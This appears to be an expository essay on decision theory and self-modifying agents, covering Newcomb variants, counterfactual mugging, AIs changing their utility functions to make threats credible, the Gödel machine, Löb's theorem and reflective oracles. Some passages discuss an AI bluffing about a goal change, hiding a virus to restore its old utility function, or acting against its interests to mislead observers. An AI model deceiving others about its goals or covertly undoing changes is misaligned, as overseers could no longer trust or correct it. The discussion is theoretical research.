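An evidential decision theorist has no reason to change its utility function before facing the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. It already takes one box, and it expects $990,000 whether the scan happened on Monday or will happen on Wednesday.

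An evidential decision theorist fails the reflective equilibrium test if both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts the million in box B if it expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing that both are full. The agent can see what is in box B when it chooses, so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. It takes both boxes, and the predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty. On Tuesday, the agent expects $11,000 if it stays as it is and $990,000 if it becomes one that takes only box B whatever it sees, so it changes.

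A causal decision theorist has to turn itself into a one-boxer before the predictor scans it, whereas an evidential one can wait until just before it sees the boxes. The evidential one would make this change on Tuesday even if the scan had been on Monday, because becoming a one-boxer would be strong evidence that the predictor had predicted this. Once they have changed, both decline to change again.

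Soares and Fallenstein also devised a case in which evidential decision theory performs badly and causal decision theory does not. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends you a letter in only two cases: there are no termites and you will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and you won't pay. If you get the letter, paying would prove that you have no termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

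Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. An agent that would pay loses $1,000,000 if it has them and $1,000 if it doesn't, for an average loss of $10,990. An agent that would refuse loses only when it has termites, so its average loss is $10,000. Before any letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist can do this arithmetic and will want to become an agent that refuses, whereas a causal decision theorist would refuse anyway.

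### An updateless agent and counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in 2009, updateless agents choose differently from agents that follow either of the older theories. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

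Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay, because paying now brings them nothing and isn't evidence of anything good. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. Either kind of agent would therefore have rewritten itself to pay if it had considered the problem early enough. An updateless agent pays without rewriting itself, because it judges its policy by the probabilities it had before the toss.

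The updateless agent also passes the test just after the coin lands tails, when passing seems hardest. Suppose somebody then offers to turn it into an agent that takes the result into account and keeps its $100. The updateless agent values this offer, like everything else, by the probabilities it started with. An agent that would accept the offer would not pay the $100, so accepting is worth nothing and declining is worth $4,950. The updateless agent therefore declines and hands over $100, although it knows it will get nothing back.

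Whether this is admirable depends partly on the starting probabilities. Suppose the agent originally thought the coin was equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and now learns that it has two tails. The predictor could never have paid the $10,000, but the agent still pays, because by its original probabilities the policy was worth $4,950. It would have refused if it had originally given two heads less than about a 1% chance.

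Self-modification will not correct poor starting probabilities either. Arbital points out that an agent wants its successors to start from its own initial probabilities, or from those probabilities updated on evidence, just as it wants them to share its utility function. An updateless agent can therefore be in equilibrium while following a policy that depends on a bad initial guess.

### Whether failing the test counts against a theory

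Meacham calls a decision rule "self-recommending", relative to a set of beliefs and utilities, if the behaviour it leads to is among the behaviour it ranks highest. A rule can fail this test through no fault of its own. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before she can bet on it, should prefer always betting on heads to whatever she will actually do, because her memory will fail. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs properly, keep their utilities and follow the rule. Even for these agents, causal and evidential decision theory are sometimes not self-recommending, which Meacham takes as an initial reason to look for another rule.

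Yudkowsky and Soares are harsher. They think the correct decision theory should endorse its own use, so one that advises agents to abandon it as soon as possible deserves credit for identifying its flaws but is a poor candidate. They also argue that if it is rational to commit yourself in advance, it is rational to act predictably as though you had. An agent that does so needs no foresight and uses no resources on commitments. They add that if causal decision theory were correct, you might have to hide textbooks on it from people you love, in case they learned it and did worse.

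Defenders of causal decision theory answer that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. Burgess (2004) argues in *The Newcomb Problem* that the problem has two stages. Until the predictor has gathered its information, you can still influence whether it puts the million in the box, so you should commit yourself to taking one box. After that, you can no longer influence this, so you should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares report that James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, also accepts that rational agents can be inconsistent over time.

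In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz explains how a rational agent could end up taking one box. The agent binds itself beforehand, turning its future self into an automaton that takes one box without deciding anything. It is rational for the agent to bind itself, but Schwarz denies that anyone can rationally *decide* to take one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a rule that helps the defenders' case, which is to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Suppose a predictor gives a million dollars to agents that follow this rule. If the prize outweighs the harm the rule does elsewhere, causal, evidential and functional decision theorists would all want to adopt the rule before the predictor examines them. Nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is the right basis for a decision. A theory's advice to abandon it can therefore be good without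 being evidence against the theory. No theory is in equilibrium in every possible environment.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet case is unfair because its predictor rewards a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. They claim only that functional decision theory is, as far as they know, stable in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. One difficulty is that a game could punish everyone who acts as a certain functional decision theorist would. Its payoffs would depend only on acts, but an agent that follows functional decision theory would always lose, while others could win.

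Schwarz questions the distinction with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but the demon who fills them puts the million in the opaque box only if you would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so committed two-boxers get $1,001,000 and committed one-boxers get $1,000. The definition of fairness excludes this case, since the reward depends on what you would do in a different problem. But Schwarz sees no reason to consider it less fair than the original, in which the demon also rewards a disposition.

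A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that vengeful demons are rare, while people constantly decide whether to trust each other by judging character, which resembles Newcomb's problem. Schwarz suspected that such everyday cases seem common only if we assume that people care only about money or pleasure, when they also care about integrity, morality and one another. If the commenter is right, most of us have good reason to become one-boxers. But this is advice about which disposition to acquire, and causal decision theorists already accept such advice when it comes early enough.

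### Riches and opportunities

In a related dispute, one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people. But Lewis couldn't turn the taunt around, because that would require a predictor who announces that he will reward whichever choice evidential decision theory considers irrational. The announcement would make that choice good news, and therefore rational by the evidential standard, which is a contradiction. Lewis concluded that the argument was a standoff.

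Later writers did find cases in which evidential decision theorists are predictably poorer. Meacham discusses one from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees earns $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, while a bet on the Red Sox earns $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Given either prediction, betting on the Red Sox leaves you $1 better off, so an evidential decision theorist always bets on them and expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

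This doesn't contradict Lewis, who considered only what an agent expects at the moment of choice. The evidential decision theorist can see its mistake before the predictor speaks, and would gladly commit then to betting on the Yankees. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes another case involving a series of choices, and argues that evidential decision theory's higher returns in Newcomb's problem show little, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other.

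In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells distinguishes doing well because of your decisions from doing well because of your opportunities. Schwarz illustrates a similar point with a dinner at which causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu and evidential decision theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal decision theorists eat better, but not because their theory is right.

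The objection works against comparing the winnings of different people, but it is less effective against the test of reflective equilibrium, in which a single agent compares its own possible successors by its own standards. On Tuesday the program can choose what opportunities it will have on Friday, and causal decision theory itself implies that it should choose the ones that come with being a one-boxer. The test can't establish that taking one box on Friday is rational for an agent that hasn't bound itself to do so.

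Defenders also can't blame every failure on predictors who reward irrationality. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan doesn't predict anything or care how Eve reasons. He cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one at a time, at ever shorter intervals. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so she should take it according to both causal and evidential decision theory. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

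Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, since she would stop after some finite number of pieces if she could bind herself. Meacham objects that this amounts to saying she would be fine in a different situation. A program that can rewrite itself is already in that situation. It can stop after a hundred pieces, but only by becoming an agent that will turn down the next piece even though taking it would make it better off.

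The forum post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* accepts such behaviour without changing decision theory by attributing the behaviour to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with your past self. On Friday, a causal decision theorist could then agree that taking the second box would gain it another $1,000, but still leave the box behind to cooperate with the agent it was on Tuesday.

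## An agent whose utility function others can read

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor responds to how an agent chooses. If others respond to the agent's utility function instead, the agent may gain by changing that function, even when it judges the change by the function it has now.

Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and holds 100 of them. A rival can take 40, leaving 60. The machine could retaliate, but the fight would use up another 30, leaving it with 30. The rival gains 40 if the machine doesn't retaliate and loses 20 overall if it does.

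After a theft, the machine gets 60 if it does nothing and 30 if it retaliates, so it does nothing. The rival foresees this and takes the 40. Threatening to retaliate wouldn't help, because the rival knows the machine will have no reason to carry out the threat.

Now suppose the machine can visibly and irreversibly replace its utility function, U, with V, which also counts paperclips but subtracts 50 if the machine lets a thief go unpunished.

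| Outcome | Score by U | Score by V |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 100 | 100 |
| Theft, no retaliation | 60 | 10 |
| Theft, then retaliation | 30 | 30 |

A machine with V would retaliate, since 30 is more than 10. The rival would lose 20 by stealing, so it does not steal, and the machine keeps all 100 paperclips. Measured by U, adopting V is worth 100 and keeping U is worth 60. Under the corrected definition, the machine is in equilibrium with V but was not in equilibrium with U.

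The details of V matter. If V added 80 for retaliating instead of subtracting 50 for failing to retaliate, a theft followed by retaliation would score 110. No theft scores 100, so the machine would prefer that the rival steal from it.

The original paperclip machine had no reason to change its function if the new one would affect only its own actions, but V also affects what the rival does. Omohundro suggested that a system might add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and show the new function to an opponent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They also address the objection that if the behaviour that follows the change is better by U, the agent could keep U and behave that way anyway. They reply that the best behaviour may include changing U. In their example, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy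 everything you value unless you adopt a different utility function.

### When the change stops paying

The machine gains only if the rival can see V, believes it is real, expects it to last, and responds to the prospect of retaliation.

| Circumstances | Keep U | Adopt V |
|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 60 | 100 |
| The rival doesn't notice the change | 60 | 30 |
| The rival thinks the change is a bluff | 60 | 30 |
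| The rival knows that U will return before the machine can retaliate | 60 | 60 |
| The rival steals whatever it expects | 60 | 30 |

A change that the rival doesn't notice is worse than no change, because the machine still retaliates. If the rival notices with probability v, adopting V is worth 100v + 30(1 − v), which exceeds 60 only when v is above 3/7, or about 43%. An agent could make its utility function visible by showing others its code or by rewriting the code to be easier to understand. Miller and colleagues add that an agent's actions also tend to reveal what it cares about, unless it acts against its own interests to mislead observers.

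The rival may see the new code and still suspect a trick. It gains 40 if the machine is bluffing and loses 20 if it isn't, so it holds off only if it thinks the chance of a real change is above two-thirds. The rival has reason to be suspicious, because a failed bluff leaves the machine with 60 and a failed real change leaves it with 30. If a real change would convince the rival 90% of the time, it is worth 93 to the machine, and a bluff is worth more if it works more than 82.5% of the time. Miller and colleagues expect many kinds of AI to look for ways to prove that such changes are real, and perhaps to favour utility functions that others can easily verify.

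Reversal is less of a danger if the changed machine makes the decision, because it judges the options by V. After a theft, it could go back to U and let the thief go, but V assigns 10 to that and 30 to retaliating. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, makes this point about a nuclear power that wants to minimise harm and comes to prefer retaliation for its own sake in order to deter an attack. If the attack comes anyway, the nuclear power no longer has its old preference, so that preference gives it no reason to drop the new one.

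The machine could still arrange a reversal before it changes, for instance by hiding a virus near its code to restore U later. If the rival thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance of this, it will steal. The changed machine doesn't want to go back either, so it has reason to search for any such virus. Miller and colleagues point out that the resources needed for the search make the original change less attractive.

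Someone else might also give the changed agent a reason to change again. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) imagines a third party who will stop the nuclear power from retaliating, but will retaliate on its behalf if it becomes peaceful. By its new preferences, the nuclear power should accept the offer and become peaceful.

The last condition fails if the rival would steal no matter what response it expected. MacIntosh recommends a more selective preference, for retaliating only against attackers who would have held off if they had expected retaliation. The machine would then keep 100 against a rival it can deter and 60 against one it can't, so it would lose nothing by changing, provided it could tell the two kinds of rival apart. But this assumes that attackers can't choose which kind to be. A rival that could choose would have a reason to rewrite itself first as an agent that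 steals regardless, because the selective machine would then let it take the 40.

### A drug that defeats a robber

The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of self-restriction central to the study of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls getting the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory, though not the book itself. He wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* that "to burn bridges behind one may suffice to undo an opponent." An army that has burned its bridges can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight.

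Parfit (1984) applies the idea in a case called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless he gets the gold from the safe within five minutes. If the owner hands it over, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't describe his car. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

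The owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and therefore asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. No threat can now make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill the owner, because the owner is unlikely to write down the number of the robber's car.

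Unlike the paperclip machine, which made its own threat believable, the owner makes himself immune to someone else's threat. The drug mainly changes how he turns his values into choices, so this case calls for the general version of the corrected definition, which covers changes to the decision procedure as well as the utility function. Drinking the drug is his best option according to the values he holds beforehand. It works under much the same conditions as in the retaliation game. The robber must see that the owner is irrational and not acting, the drug must last until the robber leaves, and the robber must care more about the gold than about carrying out his threat.

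Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. The owner is right to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that if it is in your interests to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a version of the robbery in which the robber sees the owner take the drug and already knows what it does. The owner doesn't need to behave strangely to convince him, but the drug still makes him burn his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view, burning them is rational because it results from a useful state of mind, even though it does only harm.

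Parfit's other example concerns two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb and uses threats to make the other a slave. The slave ends this by becoming someone who always ignores threats. Later, the owner of the bomb forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave hands over a coconut. In one version, rescuers have just landed, so the former slave would soon be free after giving up the coconut. The former slave refuses and both die.

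Becoming someone who ignores threats was still a good decision when the former slave made it, since a fatal lapse was unlikely. The corrected definition applies only to that decision, so it doesn't settle whether refusing to hand over the coconut is rational, which is what Parfit and Gauthier disagree about.

### Promises, bargains and competition

Promises raise the same problem as threats. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it has no reason to reward her, so she doesn't believe the promise. The AI can solve this by visibly changing its utility function so that it dislikes breaking its word. If everyone knows it could make this change, declining to make it looks like a sign of dishonesty.

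An agent that can't lie may also be unable to hide information by staying silent. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it faces. An honest agent will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence reveals weakness. If a raid does 10 units of damage and losing the castle does 100, an agent known to be able to lie loses 10 every time, while an honest one loses 50 on average.

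In bargaining, too, the benefit depends on what others do. An agent splitting $100 with someone else might change its utility function so that it hates receiving less than $80, and the other party would probably give in. But if both made this change, they would fail to agree and get nothing.

An agent can even benefit from its enemies' hostility. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might visibly change its utility function so that it hates green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would increase utility by its original function, since green paperclips are still paperclips.

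Miller and colleagues argue that such incentives could push competing AIs towards similar utility functions. They describe an environment in which many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive. An AI that is slightly less competitive than the others dies, and the AIs don't cooperate to limit the competition. Each day, every AI plays a game with a randomly chosen partner, and the two can rely on each other to cooperate only if their utility functions show that they intend to. Let p be the share of its utility function that an AI devotes to influencing others, with the rest devoted to its other goals. If AIs with a higher p get more resources, those with a lower p die, and p approaches 1.

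In a classroom example, an evil wizard destroys a starving city's remaining food, then offers to free 70% of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. People compete until nearly everyone either accepts death or is close to it. For an AI, the equivalent of self-mutilation is giving up most of its goals. It can still pass the corrected test by doing so, because an AI that devotes 1% of its utility function to paperclips may make some, while a dead AI makes none.

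Miller and colleagues make a similar prediction for people who can choose their own DNA and compete fiercely, since those who cared only about reproduction would eventually dominate. They stress that convergence among AIs is only possible, not certain. The AIs might agree to limit p, although each could cheat by making a change that only one neighbour can see. There might also be no single best function. If an aggressive AI does well against passive ones but badly against other aggressive ones, the population will contain both types.

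Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that agents' goals are very unlikely to converge. An agent that wants to improve itself, or to build a more intelligent successor, will try to preserve its goals, so convergence would have to happen despite its efforts. This is a good argument against the idea that intelligence alone leads all agents to the same goals, but agents facing competition may not try to preserve their goals, because in the environment Miller and colleagues describe, an agent that does so achieves nothing.

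A series of changes can also lead an agent far from its original utility function, even if each change looks good at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To build trust, both adopt a utility function that gives paperclips and thumbtacks a weight of one half each. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that will go to war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, and giving in would leave 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips. War scores 10 under the shared function and giving in scores 15, so they give in, and the first agent ends up hating the paperclips it originally wanted to maximise.

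The guarantee for the realistic chess player doesn't apply here, because other agents respond to changes in the agent's utility function. The paperclip maximiser could protect itself by adding a clause to the shared function that makes it refuse any further change that would be bad by its original function. But its ally would then have less reason to trust it, because the maximiser could more easily drop its concern for thumbtacks.

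### Binding a policy instead

The machine in the retaliation game may not need V. If it can visibly bind itself to retaliate after any theft, the rival won't steal, and the machine keeps 100 paperclips without changing its utility function. It also does as well as it would with V when the plan fails. For example, if the rival doesn't notice the commitment and steals, the machine retaliates and ends up with 30 paperclips.

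Intending to retaliate isn't enough. In a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, which MacIntosh discusses, someone offers you $1 million if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. You get the money even if you don't drink the toxin. But tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it, and because you know this, you may be unable to form the intention tonight.

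Kavka suggested that an agent facing a similar problem with retaliation could delegate the decision, for example to a machine that retaliates automatically. Delegating is a way of appointing a successor. The agent can keep its own utility function, but after a theft it would want to stop the successor. In the retaliation game, it would give up as many as 30 paperclips to do this, so the arrangement works only if the agent can't stop the successor.

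Gauthier wanted the agent to retaliate freely, without new preferences or a machine to force it. He argued that if adopting the intention to retaliate was rational, acting on it must be too. MacIntosh finds this incoherent. A retaliatory disposition is best before an attack, but a peaceful one is best afterwards. By Gauthier's own standard, the agent should then drop the retaliatory disposition, and an enemy that knows this won't fear retaliation. MacIntosh proposes that the agent change its preferences so that it will most want to retaliate if attacked.

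MacIntosh's objection works against an agent that chooses its policy afresh at each moment. The successor of a causal decision theorist doesn't do this, because it keeps judging its choices from the standpoint of the moment it was rewritten. If the paperclip machine became such an agent before the rival decided whether to steal, it would retaliate after a theft while still wanting only paperclips. It would also refuse any offer to release it from the policy.

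In this game, a machine with V and a machine that keeps U but judges from before the theft behave identically. The same behaviour can be described as a change of utility function or as a change of decision procedure. This is always possible because every policy maximises some utility function. Outside the game, the two machines may behave differently. If a rival takes a single paperclip, the machine with V will give up 30 more to avoid the penalty of 50. The machine with U will first work out whether a policy of punishing such small thefts would save more paperclips than it lost. A programmer could add an exception to V, but would have to think of it in advance.

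The more important difference appears when others respond to the utility function itself. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs might submit their code to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else. The machine that kept U would then look like one that won't retaliate. The rival would steal and the machine would retaliate, leaving it with 30 paperclips. A machine with V would look like one that will retaliate, so the rival wouldn't steal and the machine would keep 100. Committing to a policy without changing the utility function also won't satisfy the villain with the brain scanner.

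MacIntosh's Gift Dilemma isolates this difference. Someone will give you something you badly want, but only if you come to badly want not to have it. No policy can earn you the gift while you still want it. If you care only about having it, you should change what you want, although you will be sorry when it arrives. If you also care about enjoying it, the change may not be worthwhile. MacIntosh compares making the change to making a will, since people want their families to inherit their money even though they won't be there to enjoy the result.

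These cases are unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the outcome depends on more than the agent's behaviour. An agent may still face them, and then binding its policy is no substitute for changing its utility function.

### Wanting a different utility function

In the cases so far, the machine cared about its utility function only because of how others would respond to it. It might also care directly, for example by getting utility from the change itself. Miller and colleagues mention such an agent as an exception to their conditions, since no other agent has to be involved.

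Suppose a machine has a utility function W, which counts paperclips and adds 5 if the machine's function is anything other than W. The machine expects to make 10 paperclips. If it keeps W, it scores 10. If it switches to U, which only counts paperclips, it will behave the same way and score 15 as measured by W. The same argument works for any bonus above zero, as long as switching doesn't reduce the number of paperclips. A machine with W is never in equilibrium if U is available, but it reaches equilibrium as soon as it adopts U, because U gives no bonus for changing.

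Armstrong excludes a similar type of goal from his claim that highly intelligent agents can have almost any goal. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent might start out at any level of intelligence, but it won't stay there long. It is also hard to see how it could have become intelligent. Similarly, we would expect to find a machine with W only shortly after somebody built it.

W's effect also depends on what counts as a different utility function. If W + 1 counts, the machine can achieve its goal by adding a constant, which in this case is a real gain by its current function. If only a change in preferences counts, adding a constant achieves nothing.

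A utility function can also permanently keep an agent out of equilibrium. Let R be the number of days on which the machine's utility function differs from the previous day's, counting the addition of a constant as a difference. A machine that maximizes R adds a day to the count by switching to R + 1. The new function gives it the same preferences, so it adds another day by switching back to R, and it can gain in this way for as long as it lasts.

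Not every utility function that seems to need changing is like this. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Learning the answer will change what the AI pursues, but its utility function already covers both cases. It would have a reason to rewrite the function only to save the memory used by the half that no longer matters.

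An agent may also value keeping its utility function. Suppose the machine in the retaliation game started with a function that counted paperclips and added 50 if the machine never changed that function. Keeping it would score 60 + 50 = 110 and adopting V would score 100, so the machine would be in equilibrium and would let the rival take the 40 paperclips.

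## An agent that must trust its own reasoning

The machine in the retaliation game could calculate what it would do after each change to its utility function. An agent that wants to improve its reasoning usually can't do the same, because it would have to work out in advance every conclusion its improved self would reach. Instead, it has to use its current reasoning to judge the new reasoning in general.

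### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with some ordinary problem-solving code, which may be mediocre, and a second routine that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment, and the rewards and costs of anything the program might do. The program's utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life:

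u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + ... + r(T) | s, Env],

where s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each time step and T is the last step.

The search routine runs small programs that write proofs one step at a time. Each step either adds an axiom or applies a rule of inference to earlier steps, so the programs cannot produce an incorrect theorem. Alongside each proof, the routine keeps a candidate rewrite of the machine's code. If the proof shows that making the rewrite immediately has higher utility than leaving the code unchanged, the machine makes it. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the search routine itself.

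This is the corrected definition, including the strict-gain convention, with gains judged by proof. The machine is in equilibrium as long as it can't find a proof that changing itself would bring a strict gain.

The machine also doesn't settle for the first improvement it finds, because leaving its code unchanged includes continuing to search. Suppose it would make 10 paperclips if it never changed its code, and it finds a rewrite that would make 12. If it can expect to make 15 by searching a little longer, after accounting for the resources the search uses, then leaving the code alone is worth 15, and it can't prove that the first rewrite is better unless its axioms are wrong. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, relative to its resources and its initial method of search.

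The machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber notes that in some contrived environments the machine would never prove that any rewrite was worthwhile. He accepts this limit because he thinks people can't do much without such a proof either. But people often adopt a new method because it did well in trials, and they are often right to. A machine that insisted on proof would miss these improvements. It could also prove that a harmful rewrite was useful if its axioms about its environment were false.

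### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a harder problem that arises when the proof searcher is changed. Suppose the paperclip machine needs 10 paperclips, and takes an action only if it can prove in a formal system T that the action will produce them. Somebody offers it a faster successor with the same goal and the same rule. The machine can't predict which actions the successor will take, but it knows that the successor will first prove in T that they will produce 10 paperclips. To conclude that they will, the machine needs to know that whatever the successor proves in T is true.

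Write □φ for "T proves φ". The machine needs T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ that the successor might rely on. This seems a modest requirement for anyone who already reasons in T. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ,

where T ⊢ means "T proves". In plain words, a system can prove that its proofs of a statement are trustworthy only if it can already prove the statement. The theorem holds for any formal system that can do enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

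A consistent system T can't give the machine its assurance. Let φ be "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, which amounts to the claim that T is consistent. If T could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that means "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's methods let us write this sentence in the language of arithmetic. Assume that T proves □φ → φ.

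1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because that is what ψ means.
2. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves ψ.
3. Combining these, T proves φ. So if T proves ψ, it proves φ.
4. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. By assumption it also proves □φ → φ, and therefore □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is what ψ means, so T has now proved ψ. By step 3, it proves φ.

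The machine therefore can't approve the successor. It can't approve an exact copy of itself either, so it isn't reflectively consistent. It may still be in equilibrium, because no change looks better to it than staying the same. A satisficer in equilibrium was at least willing to appoint another like itself. The paperclip machine, however, stays as it is only because staying requires no approval. It can't prove that its own future decisions will be good, because it will also base those on proofs in T.

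Some rewrites avoid the difficulty. If the machine can prove that new code would make exactly the same decisions sooner, and that delay can only reduce the number of paperclips, it can adopt the code without establishing whether the decisions are good. The difficulty arises when the successor may reach conclusions that the machine wouldn't have reached.

### Successors that can prove less and less

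A system can prove that a weaker system is trustworthy. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that reasons in T₂ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, which can approve one that reasons in T₀. The machine that reasons in T₀ can't approve a successor that also reasons in T₀.

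A machine that starts with T₁₀₀ can therefore approve a chain of 100 successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Starting with a higher-numbered system allows a longer chain, but the machine still has to fix the chain's length at the start. It also can't use this method to approve a successor with a stronger system than its own, even if the purpose of the change was to reason better.

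Löb's theorem is more than a technicality, because unlimited trust in one's successors can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a machine has to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, and will act only on a proof that this will happen. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's successor will also act only after proving that somebody will press the button. If the machine trusts this proof, it can leave the button alone. Tuesday's successor reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

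### Ways round the obstacle

One approach restricts what the successor can do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that if a successor is free to act, the agent has to vouch in advance for its every judgment. If the successor can only think, the agent only has to accept its finding that a particular action is justified. The paper handles this easier case by adding a notion of assertibility to the formal system, so that the system can express confidence in a theorem without claiming that whatever is provable is true. For a machine that rewrites its own code, the restriction could put some parts off limits. The paperclip machine might replace its proof searcher but not the code that decides when to act. It would then lose the Gödel machine's freedom to rewrite everything.

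*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the agent's beliefs instead. Its agents never believe both a statement and its negation, but they don't always know whether they know something. This removes step 2 of the proof, where T proves that it has proved ψ, so Löb's theorem no longer follows. The logic models human-like agents with imperfect information. It suits the paperclip machine less well, because a program that can read its own code and check its own proofs would have to ignore what it finds.

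Another possibility is to give up proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses "heuristic estimators", which estimate a quantity from the arguments they are given and revise the estimate when given more. Suppose an estimator learns that there is a good argument for X being large, but isn't given the argument. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X straight away. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, because a later argument could overturn the estimate. The paper calls this kind of self-trust plausible but doesn't prove that an estimator can have it. A machine that relied on an estimator would have no guarantee that its successors' conclusions were true.

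*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers agents that use probabilities to reason about others as capable as themselves. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other's choices by reading each other's code, each would have to respond to the other's response, and no pair of definite choices would be stable. A single program can create the same problem by predicting its own output and then returning the opposite.

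Their solution is an imaginary device called an oracle that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M returns 1 greater than p?" It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but can answer at random if the two are equal. Suppose M asks whether it is more than 50% likely to return 1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle can avoid a paradox by answering yes half the time. M then returns 1 half the time, so either answer is allowed.

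An agent with this oracle can find the action with the highest expected utility even if its environment contains other agents with the same oracle. To compare two actions with expected utilities u₀ and u₁, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent describes a program that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half. If u₀ is 0.8 and u₁ is 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the first action. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

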